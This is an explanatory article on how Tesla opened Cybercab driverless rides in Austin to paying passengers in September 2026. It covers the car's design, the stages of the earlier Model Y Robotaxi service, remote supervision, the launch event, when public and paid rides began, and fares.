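# How Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Austin to paying passengers, September 2026

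## The Cybercab and Tesla's Austin service before September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin, Texas, Fortune (2026) reported. The Cybercab is a two-seat driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals. The next day, the public could request one in the app for Robotaxi, Tesla's ride-hailing service, according to iPhone in Canada's *Tesla Cybercab Officially Launches for Public Rides in Austin* (2026).

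By September 2026, Robotaxi had run in Austin for more than a year, and Fortune (2026) counted five other cities in Texas and Florida where it offered rides. Until then, all its cars were Model Ys, an SUV with the usual controls that Tesla also sells to ordinary drivers. The Model Y and the Cybercab both drive on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-based software. Private owners can subscribe to a version that a driver must supervise constantly, while Robotaxi cars run one that has to work without a driver.

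Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised a robotaxi service since 2019. Condon (2025), in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, reported that Musk first gave 2020 as the date, then postponed it by a year, and in January 2024 forecast more than a million robotaxis for 2025. The service started in 2025 with ten or twelve cars. Given these missed forecasts, it makes sense to date each step by what riders and reporters saw as well as by what Tesla announced, and the two do not always agree.

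### The car

The cabin has two seats and a large touchscreen. It has no steering wheel, accelerator, brake pedal or glove box, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), dated 4 September. Passengers can take either seat. The car is low and fairly narrow (55.4 inches tall, 69 inches wide), its two doors swing outward and upward, and the trunk holds up to 220 pounds of luggage.

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), a manual for firefighters and other rescuers, classes the car as level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation set by SAE International, an engineering body. A level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped zone, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. No human has to stand ready to take over, so the car doesn't need a steering wheel or pedals. The June manual says the Cybercab is "not typically"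 equipped with them. In August, Carscoops' *Tesla’s Cybercab Is About To Carry Real Passengers* noted that recent prototypes had appeared both with and without them, and that nobody outside Tesla knew which kind would enter service.

Eight exterior cameras film the road for the software. According to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026), two are high on the windshield, both door pillars and both front fenders have one each, and the other two are above the grille and the rear plate. A ninth camera films the cabin, and a radar in the ceiling detects whether each seat holds an adult, a child or nobody, so that the airbags can switch on or off accordingly.

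The Cybercab has no lidar, which measures distances directly with lasers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company and Tesla's main rival, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. Condon reported Musk's argument that relying on cameras alone lets Tesla deploy taxis fast, while Waymo has taken a more expensive route. Poor visibility is an obvious worry, and according to Fortune, federal investigators are examining the role of Tesla's software in several crashes in fog and sun glare. It is hard to judge how relevant those crashes are to the Cybercab because Tesla had not confirmed which version of FSD the car runs.

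The Cybercab steers and brakes by wire. A computer sends electrical signals to motors, and no shaft or hydraulic line runs from the cabin to the wheels. Each wheel has its own brake actuator, so the car has no brake fluid or master cylinder. In most cars, a by-wire system replaces a mechanical link that the driver can feel and, if the power fails, sometimes still use, but the Cybercab has no driver to use one.

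Passengers can use the touchscreen or the phone app to ask the car to pull over in situations that are not dangerous. A physical Stop button between the dome lights is for emergencies only. Pressing it ends the ride, sends the car to the side of the road and connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff. Stopping can take longer on a highway because the software first has to find a safe place.

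The door lever is the last resort and has two stages. A light pull opens the door electrically once the car has stopped, but has no effect on a ride in progress. A firm pull all the way up releases a mechanical latch that needs no power. If a passenger does this while the car is moving, the car ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at highway speed it may pull over instead. Tesla warns riders to turn their heads away from the window when using the latch in a car without power, because the glass may shatter if it is fully up.

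According to BGR, the car should automatically unlock its doors, vent the windows, cut off the high-voltage battery and call support after a crash. But Tesla warns rescuers that the doors may stay locked if the low-voltage supply fails, and that damage to the doors can also disable the mechanical latch. The outside door button needs power, so if the power is out, a rescuer has to reach in through the window and lift the inside lever.

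### From the unveiling to the first road tests

Tesla showed the Cybercab to the public on 10 October 2024, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*无方向盘、无踏板，特斯拉Cybercab量产版启动公开道路工程测试*, 2026). Musk said at the time that it would probably reach production before 2027, at a price under $30,000.

Electrek's *Tesla rolls first steering wheel-less Cybercab unit off the line* (2026) reported that the first production car came off the line at Gigafactory Texas, Tesla's Austin plant, on 17 February 2026. Whether that counts as the start of production depends on the definition. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Cybercab under "Pilot Production" and gave no annual capacity. *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings deck recap* (Juurikas, 2026) quoted the next quarterly update, in which Tesla said it had started production and listed capacity for more than 125,000 cars a year. Tesla's documents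 therefore suggest that it finished one car in February and started the production line in the second quarter. Carscoops dated the start to July, apparently confusing it with the month Tesla published the second-quarter update.

On 29 June 2026 Tesla announced that engineering tests of the first production Cybercab had begun on public roads in Austin. The car in Tesla's video had no steering wheel or pedals, and so no driver. The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026) reported that a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who rides along to step in if something goes wrong, sat in the right-hand seat. IT之家 treated the monitor as standard procedure for this phase and not as a sign that the car needed help. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, was more skeptical in *Tesla begins ‘engineering tests’ of first production Cybercab in Austin* (2026).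 He wrote that building a car without controls is hard, but that a test with an employee inside could not show whether FSD could run the car at scale without one, which was still the open question.

In July Tesla began giving employees Cybercab rides on its private factory campus. On a call that month, Musk told investors that the company needed more time to test the Cybercab's chassis and that he did not want to rush the expansion of the taxi service, according to PBS. Between that call and the launch, people in Austin filmed Cybercabs driving with nobody inside. *Tesla Cybercabs spotted without a steering wheel or human inside*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller EVANNEX, brought the videos to a wider audience, so they are weaker evidence than the June announcement. By August Tesla had also trained Austin's emergency services to deal with the car. The September launch came less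 than ten weeks after the announcement of the first public-road tests.

### How Tesla opened the Model Y service

Tesla could prepare the Cybercab launch quickly partly because it already had an app, customers and a year of operations in Austin. It had opened that existing service to riders in stages.

| From | Who could ride | Tesla employee in the car | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | People Tesla had invited, mostly investors and influencers | Safety monitor in the front passenger seat | Yes, a flat $4.20 |
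| 3 September 2025 | Anyone with an iPhone, after a wait on a list | Monitor in the passenger seat, or in the driver's seat if the trip included a highway | Yes |
| 18 November 2025 | Anyone with an iPhone, without a wait | Monitor | Yes |
| 22 January 2026 | Anyone with the app | Nobody in a few cars, a monitor in the rest | Yes |
| June to August 2026 | Anyone with the app | Nobody in some cars, now over a wider area | Yes |

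The last column never changes because Tesla charged riders from the first afternoon, which is the point later accounts most often blur. Musk announced the $4.20 fare on the morning of the launch, and Tesla picked the riders who paid it. A month later, in Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he told investors that the first drives with no one in the driver's seat had carried paying customers. Journalists still called the Austin service a pilot that autumn, which was reasonable because it had few cars, a monitor in each and a small mapped zone. IT之家 dated the opening of paid rides to the general public to 22 June 2026, but it probably got the year wrong. That date is exactly a year after paid service began and seven months after the waitlist ended.

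Tesla opened its Robotaxi app to the public late on 3 September 2025, announcing on X that it was "now available to all". Anyone could download the app and join a waitlist, though there was no Android version yet. Until then, riders had been largely investors and social media influencers, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Says Its Robotaxi App Now Open to Public Riders* (2025). Tesla required riders to be at least 13, and at least 18 to ride alone. The wait could be short, as Business Insider had already got in, according to Engadget's *Anyone can now download Tesla's iOS Robotaxi app*.

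The monitor in the passenger seat could press buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. Around the same time, Tesla added a highway to the service and moved the monitor behind the wheel for trips on it. Electrek later wrote that Tesla had moved its monitors to the driver's seat in September, without limiting the change to highway trips. Tesla's FAQ, which Asianet Newsable quoted, limited the practice to "trips that involve highway driving" and called it a cautious first step. The FAQ is very likely right, because in November reporters still described the monitor as sitting in the passenger seat.

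Tesla quietly dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2025. The date comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Access Just Went Public on iOS* (2025), which collected reports from new users, some of them in Canada, who could request a ride as soon as they had downloaded or updated the app. These reports are good evidence that the waitlist had ended by that day, but weaker evidence that every applicant gained access at once.

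At the June launch, Seth Goldstein, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Condon that he would count the service a success when anyone in Austin could download the app and use a robotaxi, which he did not expect before 2028. Five months after the launch, everyone in Austin except people with Android phones had access, but free cars were hard to find. In February 2026 Electrek put the service's availability at 19 percent.

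Musk had also said repeatedly that the monitors would be gone by the end of 2025. The Dallas Express (2025) reported that people in Austin saw Model Ys driving around empty in mid-December, and that Musk confirmed the tests. The first passengers rode without a monitor on 22 January 2026, about three weeks after Musk's deadline, but only in some of the cars. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026) quotes a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, announcing that such rides were "now publicly available in Austin". He added that only a few unsupervised cars would mix with the rest of the fleet at first, and that their share would grow.

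The public could therefore take an unsupervised ride only if one of those few cars happened to answer the request. The following week, Musk called these "randomly selected paid rides", and Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear how many had taken place. There was also little safety record to rely on. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) pointed out that Tesla had reported eight crashes of its small Austin fleet to regulators over six months of 2025, when monitors rode with the passengers.

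Some observers doubted that the monitors had really gone. According to Electrek, reports showed a second Tesla carrying the monitor behind the "unsupervised" cars. Tesla said on its January earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary, that the paid rides had neither a monitor nor a chase car. Both accounts could be true of different days, and outsiders had no way to check each ride. A follow car would affect how strongly an "unsupervised" ride supports the claim that the cars can operate without staff nearby, because an employee ten yards back can reach a stranded passenger within seconds, though they cannot press the stop button in the cabin.

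Through the spring Tesla widened the part of Austin where its cars could drive without a monitor. Miller (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution* that this area covered the whole metropolitan area from 3 June. At the end of that month, Electrek found only a handful of cars running without supervisors anywhere in Texas. Both reports can be true, but the size of the fleet probably mattered more to riders than the size of the zone. In July Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported Tesla's statement that driverless Model Ys were carrying passengers in Austin, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. By September, BGR still reported only that Tesla had removed the monitors from "some" of its Model Ys in Austin.

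Robotaxi had covered roughly 2.4 million paid miles across all its cities by the end of June 2026, according to Juurikas. That total includes the San Francisco Bay Area, where a human driver still sits behind the wheel. Paid miles accumulated noticeably faster from February.

### Remote supervision

An unsupervised ride has no Tesla employee in the car, though employees elsewhere can still help. At the June 2025 launch, Tesla put a monitor in each car and also watched the cars remotely, but it explained little about how the remote work was done until the following spring. It was then answering Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who had sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. In a report on the answers, his office argued that remote help needs far stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver than when it has one.

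Tesla replied on 26 March, in a letter that Senator Markey's office published with those of the other companies. Tesla wrote that an operator can connect to a car only after a rider or the driving software sends a request. The request joins a queue, and internal software assigns it to an operator. If a rider has called, the operator talks with them through the car's microphone and speakers. If the driving software sent the request, the operator can send advice or change the car's path. Operators can also move the car a short way forward or back, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems, or set a new destination.

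In rare cases an operator may drive the car. Tesla described this as the last step after every other measure has failed, and as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for the police or a field crew. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and from then on the car will not exceed 10 mph. (Elsewhere in the same letter Tesla wrote that direct control begins only from a standstill, which is slightly stricter.)

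May Mobility, Motional and Nuro wrote to Markey that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. Waymo wrote the same but described a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which it had never used outside training. Tesla's operators can therefore do more to move a stuck car than Waymo's can. But they can take over only when the car has almost stopped, so they cannot prevent a collision at 40 mph, whereas a monitor with a stop button at least had a chance to. When Tesla removed the monitors, remote staff took over dealing with stranded cars and worried passengers, and the software took over the rest of the job.

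Tesla employs all its operators, who work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California. The Palo Alto team is a backup for the Austin service. Operators must have held a US driver's license for at least three years and must pass a drug test and a background check. They may work no more than five days in a row. Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week.

Tesla withheld the figures that would show how heavily the service relies on remote operators. Markey had asked how many operators work at each site, how often they step in, and whether remote help had contributed to any crash. Tesla declined to answer any of these questions, citing trade secrets. Waymo also withheld some numbers, but it disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Without a comparable figure from Tesla, nobody outside the company can work out how many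 cars each operator covers.

The letter concerned the Model Y service, five months before the Cybercab took its first public passengers. Tesla has published practical instructions for the Cybercab but little about what its operators may do. A passenger can call support from the touchscreen, and the employee who answers may look through the cabin camera. If the car registers a safety event, staff may also review a short sound recording from around that moment. Police and firefighters can call a number to have Tesla immobilize the car remotely. If nobody answers, Tesla advises them to block the car on every side with obstacles its cameras can see, then open a door and keep it open, which should put the car in park.

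A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a police officer or Tesla employee can't drive a stalled one out of the road as they could a Model Y. If the rules in the March letter carry over, an operator in Austin or Palo Alto would have to steer it remotely at up to 10 mph, or a tow truck would have to move it.

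## The invitation-only event and the first public rides, 3 and 4 September

Tesla gave Cybercab rides to guests at an invitation-only event on the evening of Thursday 3 September 2026, and most likely opened them to the public the next afternoon. Many reports treat the two steps as a single launch on Thursday, an easy mistake because Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told the guests that evening that anyone could ride.

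| Austin time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, by 1:45 p.m. | Driverless Cybercabs are on the city's streets |
| Thursday afternoon | Tesla puts a form for fleet buyers on its website |
| Thursday, 4:45 p.m. | The closed event starts downtown |
| Thursday, 8 to 9 p.m. | Guests post videos of their rides |
| Friday, 5 p.m. (or possibly 2 p.m.) | The public can get a Cybercab through the Robotaxi app |

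The Thursday afternoon times come from an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *特斯拉开始收集公众购买Cybercab车队意向* (2026), which gave them in Beijing time, 13 hours ahead of Austin. The evening times come from time stamps on guests' posts on X.

### Cybercabs on the streets

By early Thursday afternoon, people in Austin were following Cybercabs and filming them on their phones. At 1:45 p.m., Musk shared a video from a Tesla blogger who had followed a driverless one through the city while two children, aged five and eight, filmed it. Musk also posted a picture of a giant Cybercab floating over the Austin skyline.

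In a story ABC News published that afternoon, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026), Bernard Condon of the Associated Press put the number of cars at "dozens". He wrote that the invitation-only event was still to come and that it was unclear how soon Musk would roll out the service.

### The event at ACL Live

Guests had to be at least 21 and show identification at the door, according to Motor1 (2026). Most came by invitation, but Tesla also raffled five places (Tesla, 2026). Each Robotaxi ride completed between 17 and 23 August counted as an entry, and people could enter without riding by mailing a handwritten card. Winners also received items worth about $25 but paid for their own travel.

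Tesla held the event at ACL Live, a downtown concert hall with about 2,700 seats. Roughly 400 people came, about half of them Tesla employees, according to a blog post by BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories (*Tesla Cybercab Launch Event Begins*, 2026). BGR described the evening as more like an employee celebration than a full product unveiling.

Tesla didn't livestream the event, although BASENOR's *Cybercab Launch Event* (2026) had told readers a few days earlier to expect a public livestream. Tesla also turned the media away, as Electrek's *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* reported. It asked guests not to share details on social media during the event, and Electrek later wrote that they reportedly had to sign non-disclosure agreements. That night Tesla released a 55-second video on YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Tesla Launches Cybercab In Lowkey, Unstreamed Event*. Nearly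 everything known about what happened inside therefore comes from guests Tesla chose, many of them investors in the company or influencers who cover it.

Musk did not attend the event, attendees told Reuters in a report carried by GDN Online. Other executives spoke for about 15 minutes on pricing plans, manufacturing and technology, and guests could look at a partly built Cybercab. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4* that Elluswamy announced Robotaxis had driven a million miles without a human behind the wheel.

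Elluswamy also made the statement that probably caused much of the later confusion about dates. Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026), which drew on a Business Insider report, has the longer version. "You can go outside, take rides," he said, adding that anyone could, because the service was "open to the entire public". Tesla did give the guests rides that evening, but the service seems to have opened to the public about a day later.

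The first videos of rides appeared on X between 8 and 9 p.m. BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab First Rides* (2026) lists nine posts with their time stamps, although its text wrongly puts them on Wednesday night. The rides may have started earlier, since Tesla had asked guests to hold back from posting. Omar Qazi, who posts as Whole Mars Catalog, filmed what he called his first Cybercab ride. Joe Tegtmeyer, another Tesla enthusiast, filmed himself watching a video of a rocket launch while the car drove him through Austin in the dark, and called the ride smooth. According to BASENOR, the cars coped with a crowded downtown and hundreds of pedestrians. The clips show that the Cybercab carried passengers in real traffic that night, but one evening of videos from enthusiasts is weak evidence of how well it drives.

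Other guests' videos showed people hailing the car through the Robotaxi app and opening its doors from their phones. The booking system the public would use was therefore already working on Thursday night.

### Whether public rides began on Thursday or Friday

Several accounts date the service to Thursday, 3 September. Reuters reported that day that Tesla was offering rides in "limited areas" of Austin. Overnight, Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026) reported the offer on Tesla's website, with no mention of an invitation. Kitson's *Tesla’s Cybercab receives warm welcome in Austin* (2026) and Condon's *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (2026) also gave 3 September.

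The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification and used the same date in its notice, writing that Tesla "began commercial deployment" on 3 September (quoted in Garcia, 2026, *Tesla Launches Cybercab Rides in Austin, Safety Already Under Scrutiny*).

Tesla's Robotaxi account on X announced that public rides would start at 5 p.m. Central Time on Friday, 4 September, according to Alvarez. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026), published that day, reported that influencers and Tesla loyalists had taken the first rides the night before and that customers could now book. BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab Is Live* (2026) gave the same order of events. Tesla also released a tutorial video for riders that Friday, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Drops Cybercab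 Tutorial Video as Austin Rides Go Live* (2026), and the rider guide has the same date.

Friday is much better supported than Thursday as the first day of public rides. Tesla had no reason to announce an opening time for a service that was already open, and the passengers reporters named on Thursday were all Tesla content creators. Most of the Thursday accounts are also consistent with a Friday opening. NHTSA was recording when the cars entered commercial service, which matters for a safety audit whether the passengers are invited guests or members of the public. Engadget described an offer on a website, and its writer did not report that any member of the public had taken a ride.

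Sawyer Merritt, who covers Tesla on X, wrote that the company had "officially started offering Cybercab rides to the public", but he may have been describing the guests' rides. BASENOR dated his post 4 September without giving an hour. It uses universal time in its lists of posts, and by universal time 4 September began at 7 p.m. on Thursday in Austin.

An ordinary customer could also have got a Cybercab on Thursday night, since riders request a Robotaxi and can't choose which car they get. None of these reports describes such a ride.

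Public rides opened on Friday afternoon, but the exact hour is uncertain. Tesla had announced a 5 p.m. start. iPhone in Canada wrote that Tesla "moved up its public booking window" to 2 p.m. because of high demand, but the article doesn't quote Tesla. The phrase could mean that the public got in three hours early, or it could refer to the daily hours of the service.

Tesla's shares rose more than 5 percent on Thursday as the cars appeared. They fell nearly 6 percent on Friday, when news of the NHTSA audit came out, erasing Thursday's gain.

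### The form on Tesla's website

On the day of the event Tesla put a new form on its website, headed "Help Us Build Our Robotaxi Network". Some of the guests saw it too, because Tesla was circulating it at the event. It was a form for businesses. Besides the usual contact details, it had fields for a company name and for the region where the applicant wanted to deploy projects, according to Electrek. The applicant then picked one of four interests:

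- buying Cybercabs for a fleet
- mobility hubs and infrastructure, meaning places and equipment to service the cars
- event collaboration
- other

Teslarati's *Tesla hints its already prepping for Cybercab fleet orders* described the choice as "one or more" of these. Electrek found that the page accepted only one, and ifeng also described the options as single-choice, so Teslarati was probably wrong on this detail. ifeng also reported that people could enter a mobile number from mainland China, where Tesla had no plans to sell or operate the car. That would be odd in an application for rides in Austin.

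Private individuals could also use the form if they wanted a Cybercab for commercial purposes, according to a new Tesla support page cited in *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start* (Alvarez, 2026). Electrek's writer called the form a betrayal of existing Tesla owners, some of whom had paid up to $15,000 for FSD on the promise that their cars could one day earn money as taxis.

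Tesla's fleet form only registered interest, as ifeng and BGR pointed out, although the headline of Alvarez (2026), *Here's the form where you can order a Cybercab fleet from Tesla*, suggested that people could use it to order cars. Teslarati wrote that a Tesla representative would follow up with people who had a commercial interest. Tesla had not published prices or delivery dates for fleet buyers, and Axios' *Entrepreneurs could hold the key to Tesla's Cybercab plans* noted that the company had disclosed nothing about the economics of a partnership.

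TechCrunch, which MediaPost quoted, took the form as a sign of Tesla's intended direction, but not as proof that it would sell cars to other operators. Electrek suspected that Tesla wanted marketing contacts. Anyone who submitted the form also agreed to receive information about Tesla's products and events, which is useful to a company trying to recover from two years of falling car sales.

There is no sign of a separate application form for a Cybercab pilot, and riders did not need one. Tesla told them in its rider guide to open the Robotaxi app, enter a destination, check the fare and waiting time, and confirm. An application page may have been online briefly without being noticed, but it would have had no obvious purpose after Friday afternoon.

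Tesla ran other sign-ups that people could confuse with a rider pilot. In June 2025 it set up a website where people could register for the service's arrival in other cities, according to Notebookcheck. The Robotaxi app had a waitlist for Model Y rides, but Tesla dropped the waitlist in November 2025. Tesla's *Cybercab Frequently Asked Questions* page has a link where people can sign up for updates.

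The August raffle is probably the most confusing of these, because entrants qualified by taking Robotaxi rides and Tesla called them "applicants" in the terms. They were applying for admission to the event. The terms don't guarantee winners a Cybercab ride, though Tesla gave rides to people who attended.

### When Tesla began charging

At the event, executives described dynamic pricing, in which fares rise with demand, and promised "a first-class experience at coach price". Reuters reported that they did not say when the fares would start. Garcia repeated that Tesla had given no date and wrote of full operations as something still to come. Both reporters were pointing out an omission from Tesla's announcement, and neither wrote that the public was riding free. A reader could still easily infer from their reports that the rides were a free pilot, with paid rides to follow later in September.

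The first reports of fares came on 4 September. BASENOR had still listed the price as an open question on Thursday night. Its update the next day, citing a post on X, reported that Cybercab fares were nearly half those of a Model Y Robotaxi. Burnett (2026), in *The Tesla Cybercab is taking paid rides in Texas*, wrote the same day that Tesla had announced paid rides in limited areas of Austin. BASENOR's later summary dated the start of paid public rides to 4 September.

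The rider guide of that date partly supports them. Riders had to review an estimated fare before they could confirm a trip, so Tesla had a fare step in place on the first public day. That alone doesn't prove that Tesla charged anyone, since it could have shown the fare and then waived it.

By 9 September the car-industry site WardsAuto was reporting that Tesla was charging for Cybercab rides, citing example prices that MotorTrend had published. If the first public rides were free, the free period lasted five days at most.

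None of these reports includes a dated receipt, which would settle the question, and Burnett and BASENOR may also have relied on the same few posts. Still, it is by far most likely that Tesla charged for rides from the first public day, because it had charged Model Y passengers from the first afternoon in June 2025 and added the Cybercab to an app that was already taking payments.

The evidence that people paid on Thursday is much weaker. It comes from Smith (2026), who wrote in *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin* that Tesla had launched the car "for paying customers Thursday night". Smith did not identify anyone who had paid. Much of the article matches Engadget's overnight report, including a quotation from Tesla's website, but the Engadget report did not mention fares.

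Tesla's guests on Thursday therefore probably rode free, as part of the event. This is uncertain because they hailed at least some of the cars through the same app that customers used the next day, and the accounts of the evening don't mention whether it charged them. There is no evidence of unpaid Cybercab rides for anyone else outside the company.

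## How riders got a Cybercab and what they paid

From 4 September 2026, anyone in Austin with the Robotaxi app could request a ride, but they couldn't choose a Cybercab. Tesla decided which car to send, and Engadget reported that this depended on group size and availability. A party of three could only get a Model Y, while someone riding alone could get either car. Tesla had registered 45 Cybercabs in Texas among several hundred driverless cars, but a solo rider's odds of getting one are hard to estimate because outsiders didn't know how many cars of either kind were carrying passengers on a given day.

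### Booking

A rider installs the app on an iPhone or Android phone and signs in with a Tesla account, which people can create without owning a Tesla. The rider then enters a destination and confirms the fare and wait time. Tesla's *Robotaxi* support page doesn't mention party size, although the app must collect it if Tesla uses it to assign cars.

The app shows how long the car will take to reach the rider but not how long the trip will last, according to *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026). Passengers see an estimated time of arrival on the car's touchscreen during the ride, so they may not learn of a detour until they are in the car.

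On the morning of 3 September, Tesla updated the app to include the Cybercab and show how many seats a car has. Engadget reported that riders couldn't choose between the two models. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi App Adds Official Cybercab Support and Seating Display* (2026) had inferred from the update that they would be able to, but Engadget's report is later and more specific. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* (2026) added that Tesla had not told the public how to improve their chances of getting a Cybercab.

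Engadget wrote that riders had no choice of car "at least for now", and it is unclear whether Tesla changed this later in the year. At least one rider still managed to compare prices for both cars on the same trip. He may have requested the ride twice, or entered a party too large for the Cybercab.

### From pickup to drop-off

The car waits at the pickup point for seven minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the ride. Tesla gave this figure before the Cybercab joined the service. Cybercabs all look alike, so the light bar on the front of each one changes to a color that the app shows to the person who booked it, along with the license plate. When the car detects that person's phone, the nearest door opens automatically unless something is in the way.

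The Cybercab closes its own door after the passenger buckles up, and the passenger then taps Start Ride on the touchscreen. The car won't leave until everyone has buckled up and the doors and trunk are shut. Once it is moving, a motor takes up any slack in the belts. In a Model Y, passengers open and close the doors themselves, and forgetting to close one can keep the car from leaving.

During the ride, passengers can use the touchscreen to adjust the temperature and the seats, play music or games, and sign in to their own media accounts. They need their phone to change the destination. Tesla removes their data from the car at the end of the trip, but saves climate and seat preferences in a profile for the next trip.

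Joe Tegtmeyer, who rode on 3 September, noticed that riders control most of the car's functions from the app. Owen Sparks, a Tesla owner who took several rides, complained that there was no good place to put a phone, a small omission that is more annoying because riders need the app. He put his in the cup holder, where it slid around in turns, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla is asking Cybercab passengers what they want added to the Robotaxi*.

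The touchscreen also has a virtual joystick for Tesla employees, who have used it to reposition cars at a charging station. A rider filmed it, according to *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026). An employee who reaches a stalled Cybercab can therefore probably move it without a remote operator or a tow truck, as long as the screen still works.

The screen has Support and Pull Over buttons, an orange symbol that means the microphone is on, and a green one for the cabin camera. After a collision, the car should stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. If nobody in the car answers the support call, Tesla will call 911, according to its *Get Support With Robotaxi*.

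At the destination, the car parks and flashes its hazard lights. The passenger taps Open, takes any luggage out of the trunk and completes the trip in the app. The doors then close, and Tesla uses the cabin camera to check for mess and forgotten belongings. It charges $50 for spills and minor stains and $150 for smoking or bodily waste, and keeps lost property for ten business days. Receipts are in the app's ride history.

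### Who could ride and what they could bring

Tesla applied the same age limits to the Cybercab that it had set for the Model Y in 2025. Riders must be at least 13, and those aged 13 to 17 must ride with an adult. The Cybercab has only two seats, so a parent can take at most one teenager.

Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules*, in a version from before the Cybercab launch, add conditions for the whole service. Only adults can book, and they can't book a ride for somebody else. They have to stay with their guests throughout the trip, and minors need the consent of a parent or guardian. Tesla allows no animals except service animals for disabled riders.

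By mid-2026 Tesla had apparently relaxed the age limit for the Model Y, excluding only children under 8, according to The Blaze. If so, a parent with a ten-year-old could ride in a Model Y but not a Cybercab, even though the Cybercab seats two. None of the published accounts explains how the app would determine a passenger's age.

The Cybercab has no LATCH anchors, the metal fittings that child seats clip into in most American cars, so riders must secure a booster seat with the seat belt. The lack of anchors hardly matters for now, because Tesla bars the children who normally use booster seats. Tesla states that younger children are not allowed "at this time", so it may intend to admit them later. On 3 September the Tesla commentator and investor Sawyer Merritt shared a demonstration of child seats in the car, according to BASENOR's *Cybercab Accessibility Features* (2026).

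The trunk has 20.2 cubic feet of space, which is generous for a two-seater. Tesla says it can fit two checked suitcases and two carry-ons, or a large folded stroller.

A small folded wheelchair fits too, but there is no driver to lift it into the trunk, so a wheelchair user who can't do this needs to bring a companion, who takes the other seat. The wheelchair user must also be able to move into the car's seat, because the Cybercab can't carry a passenger who stays in a wheelchair, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab's Accessibility Features Confirmed by Lead Engineer*. Musk said in September 2025 that Tesla was developing a separate vehicle for such passengers, but Tesla had not published any details.

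Tesla's rider guide does not list operating hours. The Model Y service in Austin ran from 6 a.m. to midnight when it opened in June 2025, according to The Driven's *Tesla lifts Robotaxi prices by up to 40 pct* (2026). The Dallas service ran until 2 a.m. when it opened in April 2026. The Austin hours in September 2026 were probably in that range, and the first videos show Cybercabs carrying passengers after 8 p.m.

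### The fare

Tesla changed its Austin fares at least three times before the Cybercab arrived. It began with a flat $4.20 fare and later charged $1 plus $1 a mile. On 7 March 2026 it raised the base fee to $3.25, as Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026) reported. Within ten days it changed the fare to $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile. The price of a five-mile trip had risen from $4.20 to $6, then $8.25, then $10.

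TeslaMagz's *Tesla starts driverless ride service in Dallas and Houston* (2026) gave a slightly different formula in April, $3.25 plus $1.40 a mile, which makes the same trip $10.25. A receipt from Dallas suggests that this is wrong. Hareyan's *Day One Data From Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas* reported a fare of $6.15 for 2.25 miles, which matches a base fee of $3.00 exactly, while $3.25 would give $6.40. TeslaMagz probably combined the old base fee with the new rate per mile. ThePricer, writing in August or later, still gave $3 plus $1.40 a mile as the last reported formula for Austin, and warned that quotes in the app might differ.

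By September they differed. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber* (2026) collected fares that Merritt and Tegtmeyer posted on X, two of them with distances. The table compares them and the Dallas receipt with the March formula.

| Trip | Car | Fare | March formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, April, 2.25 miles | Model Y | $6.15 | $6.15 |
| Austin, 2 September, four rides, 8 miles in all | Model Y | $27.25 | $23.20 |
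| Austin, 9 September, 19.4 miles | Cybercab | about $27.35 | $30.16 |

Merritt paid 17 percent more than the formula gives for his Model Y rides. Tegtmeyer paid 9 percent less than it gives for his Cybercab ride, close to $1.40 a mile with no base fee. Two riders are too few to reconstruct a price list, especially since Tesla executives had just told guests at the launch that fares would vary with demand. But the figures fit the early reports that Tesla was charging less for the Cybercab.

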